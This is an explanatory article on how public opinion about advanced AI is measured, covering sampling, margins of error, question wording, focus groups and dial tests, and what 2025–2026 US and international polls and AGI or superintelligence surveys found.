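# Public opinion on advanced AI and how focus groups shape talk of AI risk

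## How researchers measure what people think about AI risk

Public opinion research on advanced AI examines how people outside the field understand the technology, what they hope and fear it will do, and how far their answers depend on the words they hear. Polling firms, universities, governments, AI companies and campaign groups do this research. Two recurring questions are what people understand when someone tells them about advanced AI and who uses that knowledge.

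People with very different aims use research on public opinion about AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists developers making design choices, civil society groups that want to advocate effectively, policymakers and the media. Researchers who built the review's database of surveys argue in Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that technologists and policymakers need to understand the public to reach their goals, "whatever they may be". A group that wants to stop the most powerful AI and a company that wants to build it can hire the same focus group moderator, and both will learn which words alarm people. Companies and political pollsters generally keep their findings private.

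Four terms recur. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though people disagree about how capable it must be to qualify. Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people at nearly everything. (Since September 2026 US federal bodies have also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an American who sees the word in a poll may be thinking of an ordinary chatbot.) Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes very large-scale harm, either through people's use of it or by itself. Existential risk is the narrower chance that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. A cyberattack that blacked out a continent for a month would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover. Someone who tells a pollster that AI could be catastrophic therefore doesn't necessarily mean that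 it could cause human extinction.

### Polls and the people who answer them

Pollsters choose a population, such as all US adults or likely voters, and ask a sample of it the same questions with the same answer options. They then weight the replies so that the sample better matches the population. If the sample has too few people under 30, for example, each of them counts as slightly more than one person. The result is an estimate of how many people in the population would pick each answer. It doesn't show why they would pick it or whether they had thought about the subject before.

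How pollsters recruit a sample usually matters more than its size. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022), the pollsters' professional body, distinguishes probability samples, which pollsters draw at random from a list of nearly the whole population, from nonprobability samples such as opt-in online panels. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, Courtney Kennedy explains that Pew, a nonpartisan US research organisation, recruits its probability panel by picking home addresses at random and writing to the people who live there, so nobody can volunteer. Opt-in panels are open to anyone, and people often join by answering an advertisement that promises a reward for each survey.

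Opt-in samples are cheaper than probability samples, and researchers studying opinion on AI have relied on them heavily. Dreksler and colleagues found probability samples in only 18% of 112 studies. In another 43%, researchers recruited people online without quotas or adjustments. These figures come from a database that covers 2014 to 2023 and consists mostly of academic work, so they reflect academic practice better than campaign polling.

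Survey rewards attract people who tick boxes for the money. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults from November 2024. In that survey, 10% of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. In an earlier Pew comparison, only 1% to 2% of people on probability panels behaved similarly. Removing everyone who fell for a trap question cut the share who answered yes to at least 10 questions from 7% to 1%. Matching respondents to voter files, a check that political pollsters favour, raised that share to 12%, because it removed many honest people who had declined to give a name and address.

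Insincere answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excluded opt-in polls from a comparison of AI surveys and cited one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked its probability panel the same question and got 3%. Kennedy is more willing to accept opt-in polls. She says they may give similar results to probability polls for the opinion of all adults on a topic, but fail for young adults and for rare beliefs or behaviours. If she is right, an opt-in estimate of how many adults worry about AI is probably close to correct, but an opt-in estimate of how many people under 30 expect AI to kill everyone is much less trustworthy.

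AI may make the problem worse, though the evidence so far is weak. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. Fewer than 1% contained text that a human probably had not written, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had earlier shown that chatbots could infiltrate such surveys, objected that outsiders cannot check the tool.

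### The margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample misses the true figure by some amount through the luck of the draw. The margin of error describes how large that miss is likely to be. For a share p among n people drawn at random,

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that if a pollster repeated the poll many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. Pollsters usually set p at 0.5, which gives the largest margin. For the 1,007 likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1007), or about 3.1 percentage points.

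The institute's published margin of error is 4.2 points, compared with 3.09 for a simple random sample of 1,007 voters. Weighting is the likely reason for the difference. Counting some respondents more than others increases the variance of the results, and statisticians call this increase the design effect. It is usually approximated as n × Σw²/(Σw)², where n is the number of respondents and w is each person's weight. If 50 of 100 people count as half a person each and the other 50 as one and a half, the design effect is 100 × 125/10,000 = 1.25, so the sample provides only as much information as 80 equally weighted people. Because the margin depends on the square root of the variance, the design effect in the institute's poll is (4.2/3.09)², or about 1.85. Its 1,007 voters therefore provide as much information as a simple random sample of roughly 544.

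The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania publishes its design effect, 1.67, so readers can check its margin of error. The simple margin for its 1,320 respondents is 2.70 points. Multiplying that by √1.67 gives 3.49, and the centre reports 3.48. Two polls of the same size can differ a good deal in precision. *AI Principles* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters, has a margin of 4.7 points, which implies a design effect of about 2.3.

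Subgroup results are less precise than headlines suggest. In a survey of 1,000 people with a margin of 3 points, a subgroup of 200 has a margin of 6.9, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). The same guide restricts margins of sampling error to probability samples, which would exclude much of the polling on AI. AAPOR's position has shifted, however. Since 2015, its code has let pollsters report precision for opt-in samples if they describe the underlying model in detail (AAPOR, 2016). At the association's conference in May 2026, the pollster Gary Langer quoted its older text, which calls a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading" (Langer, 2026). Both positions are defensible. A modelled margin can describe random noise if the model is right, but it leaves out any differences that remain after weighting between people who join survey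 panels and people who never would. Like any margin of error, it also leaves out the effects of badly worded questions.

### How wording moves answers

Many of the highest figures on AI come from questions that ask people whether they agree or disagree with a statement. Pew Research Center warns against this format in *Writing Survey Questions* because some people, more often the less educated and less informed, tend to agree with whatever they read, which is known as acquiescence or agreement bias. Hill and Roberts (2023) measured this bias in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, using 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. They wrote a reversed version of each question and randomly assigned respondents to one of the two. For example, some judged the claim that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others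 judged the claim that he had not. Without agreement bias, both versions would give the same estimate of how many people believed in the endorsement. On most questions the two estimates differed, and in the worst cases the bias inflated the estimated share of believers by 40 to 50 percentage points.

The same design lets researchers correct for the lean towards agreeing. Suppose a share b of people really hold a belief and the lean shifts the result by a. The original wording gives b + a, the reversed wording gives b − a, and their average is b. If 70% endorse a claim under the original wording and 50% endorse it under the reversed wording, the best estimate is 60%, with a bias of 10 percentage points. The method assumes that the lean is equally strong in both directions.

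Hill and Roberts studied political rumours and facts, so their figures do not apply to AI, but their explanation might. People may agree by default when they do not know how to respond, and few have had occasion to form a view on superintelligence. Asking people to choose between two opposed statements is safer, and 80% choosing one of them is stronger evidence of what people think than 80% agreeing with a single statement.

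Offering a middle answer can also change a survey's results. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026 the shares were 9%, 52% and 37%. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives and reported no middle category; 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. The negative shares are similar, but the positive share is almost four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll. The lack of a middle category may explain part of that gap, but the two polls also asked different questions, and Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone. Leaving the middle answer out of a summary can also mislead readers. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits,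 and 43% thought the two were about equal. Reporting only the first two figures would suggest a two-to-one split and omit the largest group.

People with no opinion need a way to say so, but only 11% of the surveys in the review's database offered a "don't know" option. Other difficulties in the review are harder to fix. "AI" may mean a chatbot to one respondent and a self-driving car to another. The technology changes between surveys, and researchers share few tested measures, so two studies of trust in AI may not measure the same thing. Repeated questions are also scarce. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running US tracker, although Pew had been asking since 2021 whether people were more excited or concerned about AI, with a change of wording after the first round. They judged the polls they had reviewed "not particularly useful yet" for understanding how the public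 thinks about AI risk.

### Focus groups and dial tests

Focus groups are small, usually with fewer than a dozen people per session, and the participants are often alike in some respect, such as politics or sex. A moderator asks broad questions, then specific ones, and presses people for their reasons. The moderator may also show the group a video or a definition. Analysts then search the recordings for recurring arguments and phrases. Pew uses focus groups to learn how people understand a question before including it in a survey.

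The method's strength is that it shows what people bring up unprompted, which a list of answers can hide. In Pew's polling after the 2008 presidential election, 58% of voters picked the economy from a list as the issue that had mattered most to them. Among those who had to answer in their own words, only 35% named the economy, and 43% gave an answer that was not on the list. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* collects spoken answers to get the same richness from a poll-sized sample, though someone still has to sort those answers into categories before anyone can count them.

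Focus groups can't reliably show what share of the public holds a view. One set of groups on AI had 36 participants in total. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random, which they had not, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points. Participants also hear one another, so if a confident speaker calls AI takeover a film plot early on, the later answers are no longer independent.

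A dial test adds a continuous measurement. *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates* describes the version familiar from television, in which each viewer turns a handset dial right to approve and left to disapprove, and software averages the readings into a line that moves across the picture. The usual sample is 20 to 30 people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes from two rounds of such sessions, in which conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women reacted to messages about AI risk. The line shows at which sentence approval rose or fell, which a single rating at the end would not. But a dial measures only one dimension. A listener who finds a warning about extinction both convincing and hateful could turn it either way, and only the discussion afterwards will reveal both reactions.

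### Message tests and survey experiments

A message test is a survey that compares people's reactions to several versions of an argument. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, tested statements about AI from prominent people to see which ones voters found most compelling (*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The most popular statement favourable to AI was from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about faster scientific progress. Of those surveyed, 38% agreed with it, 18% disagreed and 44% did neither. Tests like this rank messages by appeal but do not measure persuasion, because a person who already held the view will also rate the message highly.

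Researchers use survey experiments to test whether wording changes people's opinions. They randomly assign respondents to two or more groups, give each group a different text or wording, and ask everyone the same final question. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, so a difference in answers that is too large to be chance must come from the text. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy and 34% foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism" for the other half, 33% chose domestic policy and 52% the war. This is an example of a framing effect, in which people's answers change because the wording stresses some aspects of an issue over others.

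Experiments that test whether reading a paragraph about extinction changes people's answers need more participants than they appear to. If a pollster splits 1,000 people into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is 1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 6 percentage points, before any allowance for weighting. The experiment could easily miss a smaller effect. Most such experiments also record answers within minutes of the reading, without presenting a counterargument.

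### Belief, priority and action

An attitude is what someone thinks or feels about an issue, and salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with others. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and 6% named AI among their two most important issues. The title overstates the result, because a voter who can name only two issues could dread AI and still put the rent and a sick parent's medical bills first. Salience also changes over time. In January 2026, the US polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, but AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

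Willingness to act is a separate matter, and researchers have rarely measured it. Across the studies in the review's database, 88% of the questions concerned knowledge and judgements about AI, 4% concerned emotions and 7% concerned behaviour. Dreksler and colleagues cite work by Horowitz and others, who found that people were consistently less willing to use various autonomous AI systems than to support policies allowing them. Stated intentions are weak evidence of what people will do, since people are known to overstate even how likely they are to vote. Researchers studying mobilisation (getting people to sign, donate, protest or vote over an issue) get better evidence by offering respondents a real petition and counting the signatures.

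## What national polls of 2026 say about AI

In all five of the 2026 polls that Roser compared in November, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. The ratio of negative to positive views ranged from less than two to one to almost six to one, depending on the question. Roser included only polls with probability samples, so the spread can't come from people who join opt-in panels for the rewards.

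### Five polls and the middle answer

The pollsters asked different questions. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The March poll in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also asked people to choose between harm and good, but in their "day-to-day lives" and with no middle answer. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked what impact AI will have on the United States over the next 10 years, on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative.

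| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative answers per positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% | 4.3 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 39% | 35% | 18% | 2.2 |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% | not offered | 34% | 1.6 |

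Ipsos ran the fifth poll in October for ABC News and The Washington Post, asking 2,545 adults whether AI is good or bad for society. According to Roser, 17% called it "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good".

The Gallup and Quinnipiac polls are the most comparable, because both asked about harm and good. Quinnipiac's harm figure is 16 points higher than Gallup's, and its good figure is 25 points higher. If the difference arises because Quinnipiac didn't offer "equal amounts" as an answer, slightly more of the people who choose that answer lean towards good than towards harm. The comparison is rough, since Gallup asked about society over the web and Quinnipiac asked about daily life by telephone. But an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), gave almost the same result as Quinnipiac's, with 57% saying AI's costs outweigh its benefits and 34% saying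 the opposite. So about a tenth of Americans are clearly positive about AI, and perhaps another quarter will favour it if a pollster makes them choose.

Some adults are both concerned and excited about AI. When Quinnipiac University asked about each feeling separately in March, 80% were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. Opinions also vary widely by area, which a general question about AI can hide. Annenberg found that 57% expect AI to be good for medical research and 16% expect it to be bad. On personal privacy, 6% expect a positive impact and 69% a negative one.

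Poll results may depend as much on what people picture when they hear "AI" as on the answers they can choose from. Ipsos found Americans evenly split in 2025, with 42% seeing more benefits than drawbacks and 41% the reverse, while Pew found far more concern than excitement. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven tried to explain the difference. It asked 500 adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Among those who mentioned only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who mentioned effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

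The gap is large, but nobody assigned people to think about themselves or about society. Someone who already dislikes AI may cite job losses when an interviewer asks for reasons. Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives, and a majority still expected more harm than good, which also fits the explanation poorly.

### Concern about human survival

In September, Quinnipiac University asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Of those polled, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser adds the first two figures and concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

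He is right in a minimal sense, because people are unlikely to be concerned about something they think is impossible. Some of the people who were "not so concerned" may also see a small risk that they expect engineers to deal with. But most readers will take the sentence to mean more than a one-in-a-million chance, and Quinnipiac didn't ask how likely the threat was. The words "could" and "potentially" each make it easier to express concern about an unlikely threat. Concern depends on both how terrible an outcome would be and how probable it is, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned.

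Some respondents may also not have been judging survival in particular. When Quinnipiac asked in March how concerned people were about AI, 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. The September answers about human survival were similar. Perhaps people who worry about AI in general also worry that it will threaten humanity, or perhaps some of them used the survival question to express a general unease. The two polls surveyed different people, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. But only about 2% gave no answer on survival, compared with 13% on whether AI would do more harm or good in daily life. This gives some support to the second explanation, because more people would probably have given no answer if they had been trying to estimate a risk to the species.

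In the poll that Jain reported, only 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, whereas 73% of Americans said they were worried about AI and human survival. The samples differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in wording between "likely" and "concerned that it could". It remains unclear how many Americans believe the risk is serious.

The 73% figure also doesn't measure fear of an AI takeover, because concern about survival could include fear of a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen. Quinnipiac University also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Even if everyone in the 33% was also concerned about survival, at least 40% of adults were concerned about survival without naming autonomous agents as the greater worry, though many of them may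 fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Both polls came amid public warnings about rogue AI agents, so some of this concern may fade as news coverage declines.

### The pace of development

Questions about the speed of AI development give steadier results. In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults whether AI was developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said yes and 8% thought it too slow. Another 27% said the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center found that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly,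 while 16% chose "not sure" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Pew's extra option seems to have reduced the shares saying "about right" and "too slowly" but hardly changed the share saying "too quickly".

Most of that majority would accept slower development. CBS concluded from its September poll that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Quinnipiac University gave people four options that month; 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS's conclusion is therefore true on balance, but a large minority does want development to stop, at least until those evaluations are possible.

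Fortune reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half said it about promoting innovation. People rated each aim separately and didn't have to choose between them. "Human control" is also easy to endorse. It could mean an off switch for a superintelligence or a doctor who checks a chatbot's diagnosis, and someone who has never thought about an AI takeover would still be in favour.

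Distrust of AI companies may partly explain why people want them to slow down. In September, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In May, when CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to encourage, 78% said replacing human workers, 78% said the companies gaining power for themselves, and 71% said scientific and medical advances. Most people evidently think the companies have both good and bad aims.

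### Changes since 2021

Pew's question about concern and excitement gives the longest series. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that the share who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who are more excited fell from 18% to 9% over the whole period. In 2021 Pew introduced the question with a definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but that wording can't explain the jump from 2022 to 2023, because those two surveys used the same words. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, just before the jump.

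Overall concern about AI has stayed flat since 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Concern in the older group fell in every survey over that period. Age groups have wider margins of error than the full sample, but three falls in a row are unlikely to be chance. Accounts of young people turning against AI are correct, but they leave out the decline in concern among their parents' generation.

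Gallup's findings are similar to Pew's for young adults but differ for adults overall. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who say AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Among all adults, the share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew didn't find a similar improvement in attitudes before 2026, perhaps because people can come to see more good in a technology and still feel uneasy about it.

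Quinnipiac's polls show the sharpest recent change. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, while the share with no opinion fell by seven, from 18% to 11%, so it looks as if the rise came mostly from people forming an opinion rather than changing one. By September the share expecting more harm was little changed, at 53%.

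The share of respondents who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has risen in all three series. It rose from 64% to 71% in two years in Pew's surveys, from 73% to 79% in one year in Gallup's, and from 56% to 70% in under a year in Quinnipiac's.

### Republicans and Democrats

In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Bishop, 2025) reported that the gap had closed. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) also describes a shift along party lines since late 2024, when 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans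 trusted AI to act in the public interest. The presidency has changed hands since then, and President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down. Partisans may be reacting to his position, though these polls don't test that.

Most Democrats and Republicans are concerned about AI, but Democrats are more likely to be very concerned. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned. Counting those who were somewhat concerned raises the figures to 89% and 78%, which narrows the gap from 21 points to 11. The gap was 22 points on the AP-NORC question about speed, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying "too fast". In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

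Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation had the smallest gap between the parties, but it was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy.

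### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how concerned or excited they were about it. Pew's *Concern and excitement about AI* gives the median shares across those countries as 34% more concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited. Half of Americans were more concerned, a share that only Italy matched, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The share was 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. "More excited" was not the most common answer in any country.

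Pew asked about AI again in 2026, in 37 countries. In *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, Lippert (2026) reports that concern has grown in some places and is especially widespread in high-income countries. This may be because rich countries have more office work for AI to take over, but South Korea is also rich, and South Koreans were among the least worried in 2025.

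### AI among voters' priorities

Voters call AI urgent when a pollster asks about it alone. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll from May in which 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said very urgent. These ratings don't show how voters rank AI against other issues, because the same voter can also call inflation, crime and health care extremely urgent.

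AI ranks low when polls compare it with other issues. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters put it in their top two. It also placed low in Blue Rose Research's ranking, but that dates from January, before the September warnings about rogue agents, so AI may well have moved up since.

People may give AI a low priority because they expect it to hurt somebody else. In March, 70% told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that it would make their own obsolete, including 10% who were very concerned. The 70% and 30% figures were 56% and 21% in April 2025, so the gap has grown from 35 points to 40. Annenberg, which also asked about shorter hours, found that 41% of employed people were worried.

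The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people in spring and summer 2026. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while their view of AI's impact on the country barely changed. Among people who opposed a local data centre in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% picked electricity costs from a list of possible reasons and 64% picked water use. By October, data centres had become prominent in several major midterm races, but people who vote because of their electricity bills may not tell pollsters that their issue was AI.

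## What people are asked when a poll says "AGI" or "superintelligence"

Pollsters can ask about AI in general without defining it, but they usually have to define AGI or superintelligence before asking the question, because many people have no picture of either. Respondents then judge the machine in the definition, so two samples with identical opinions may give different answers if one reads about a computer that can do any intellectual task and the other reads about one that can outmanoeuvre whole organisations.

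### How many people know the terms

In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 95% of American adults had heard at least a little about AI, and the share who had heard a lot had risen from 26% in 2022 to 47%. Fewer people know the vocabulary. In April 2026, YouGov tested whether Americans knew what "LLM" stands for (large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT), and 34% got it right. People who use AI every day did only slightly better, at 41%. The gap between generations was wider, with 60% of Gen Z and 18% of baby boomers answering correctly.

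No pollster seems to have published a similar test for "AGI". The term is probably no better known than "LLM", since both are industry abbreviations that chatbot users don't need to know. Anyone can guess what "superintelligence" means from its parts, but they may guess wrong, especially now that US federal bodies use "super intelligence" for AI in general.

Even someone who knows the term "AGI" may have a different machine in mind from the pollster. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the meaning has narrowed. The term first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most people in the field dropped the physical tasks. More recently, some have kept only the "economically valuable" work done at a computer. Pollsters are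 therefore right to supply a definition, but they have to choose among several that describe different machines.

### Surveys before 2025

In *General attitudes toward AI* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe report an early test of whether labels matter. They randomly assigned each of 2,000 Americans to read a statement that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. Overall, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the differences between the labels were too small to distinguish from chance.

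People evidently pictured different things under different labels, even though they wanted careful management for all of them. Few people would disagree that a powerful technology needs careful management, so a label had little room to change the answer. In another experiment in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe gave each respondent one of four terms ("artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") without defining it, and asked which of ten products use it. The term affected the answers for nine of the ten. Among people who got "artificial intelligence", 63% picked virtual assistants and 56% picked driverless cars, but most thought that Google Search and Netflix recommendations did not use AI. All ten products used AI or machine learning.

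In a survey that predates ChatGPT, Zhang and Dafoe also asked whether people supported developing AI. Respondents first read a short definition and five examples drawn at random from a list that included translation and disease diagnosis. After seeing these mostly helpful examples, 41% were in favour, 22% were against and 28% were neutral. The same respondents were slightly less supportive of developing "high-level machine intelligence", a term for much more capable AI. Their average support was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale, roughly the same as if one person in four had moved down by one step.

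Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University asked about AGI by name, defining it as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task a human can. They asked whether building one was possible, whether anyone should build it, and whether it should have the same rights as a person. They surveyed nearly 500 American adults in March 2021 and nearly 500 others in April 2023, according to *What does the American public really think of AI?* (2024), a summary from their university. Both groups weakly favoured building AGI. The 2023 group was more convinced that it was possible and more firmly against giving it rights.

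The two surveys found no change in views on building AGI, even though ChatGPT came out between them, but they drew on different pools of respondents. Jones and Skiena used Google Surveys in 2021 and had to switch when Google closed it in late 2022. They moved to Prolific, an opt-in panel whose members are presumably more comfortable with computers than most adults. If Americans in general had turned against AGI while Prolific's members stayed favourable, the two surveys could have missed the shift.

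In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which believes government regulation can reduce the harm from AI, paid YouGov to survey 1,118 American voters and got a very different result. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63% agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. About four in five of those with an opinion agreed.

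That figure is probably inflated, because respondents judged a single statement and people tend to agree with statements they are shown. PC Gamer describes the question as one about "delaying super intelligence" but the answer as support for preventing it from ever existing. A voter who wants five more years of safety research would support a delay and oppose a permanent ban. The article also treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing, and its writer suspects that respondents were thinking of Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He may be right, but respondents weren't asked what they had in mind.

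### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that tries to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks, published the most detailed survey of this kind. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the respondents as randomly selected and gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. The real uncertainty is larger because that figure does not account for weighting.

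Respondents read about "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI", which correspond roughly to AGI and superintelligence. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that can pursue complex goals independently and "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". A list of examples followed:

- carrying out original research from start to finish without human guidance
- diagnosing and treating patients as well as a specialist
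- executing business plans that last several years
- writing software for critical infrastructure
- drafting binding contracts
- teaching university courses
- learning entirely new skills unaided.

Superhuman AI meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The examples included making scientific discoveries beyond human reach, solving centuries-old philosophical problems, and coordinating global shipping better. They also included planning that could outmanoeuvre human organisations, such as in a military campaign, and AI that improves itself and designs its successors.

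Besides defining a term, each description named companies trying to build such systems and said that people disagreed about whether anyone should. For expert-level AI, respondents read that supporters expect "many benefits" and critics warn of "significant risks"; for superhuman AI, the benefits became "enormous" and the risks "extreme". They also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. A sceptic could fairly say that the survey measures reactions to a short briefing, but the briefing gave both sides, and respondents didn't simply accept what it said. Few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, despite having just read that many researchers think it could.

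On expert-level AI, 17% said nobody should ever develop it, and another 40% would allow it only after proof that people can control it and make it safe. For superhuman AI the shares were 30% and 34%. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) combines the two answers into a headline figure of 64% against superhuman AI under current conditions. The sum is correct, but it joins people who want a permanent ban to people who would welcome the technology after enough testing. Only 5% wanted either kind of AI "as quickly as possible". A further group was content with normal business development, which brings the share who accept the current path to 17% for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI. (The firm's own summary puts the expert-level figure at just under one in ten, which contradicts its tables.)

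Respondents also rated several policies separately. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, testing like that for medicines had about the same, and an immediate pause until someone proves the technology safe had 64%. Since 73% and 64% add up to 137%, at least 37% of respondents supported both slow development and a pause. Regulation "like software" was also more popular than the pause, although software companies can usually release a product without anyone's approval. The Future of Life Institute mentions the medicines comparison and the pause in its text but not software. People clearly want more oversight, but it is uncertain which kind they would choose, because respondents could support every policy.

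About half of respondents (49%) thought expert-level AI would arrive within two years, and the same share thought superhuman AI would arrive within five. Most expected companies to go ahead, with 75% predicting that someone would develop expert-level AI and 67% superhuman AI. About half thought expert-level AI would come with minimal safeguards. Two-thirds put the chance of significant harm to humanity at 61 or more out of 100, but the question specified AI "without proper safeguards", which makes it easier to give a high number.

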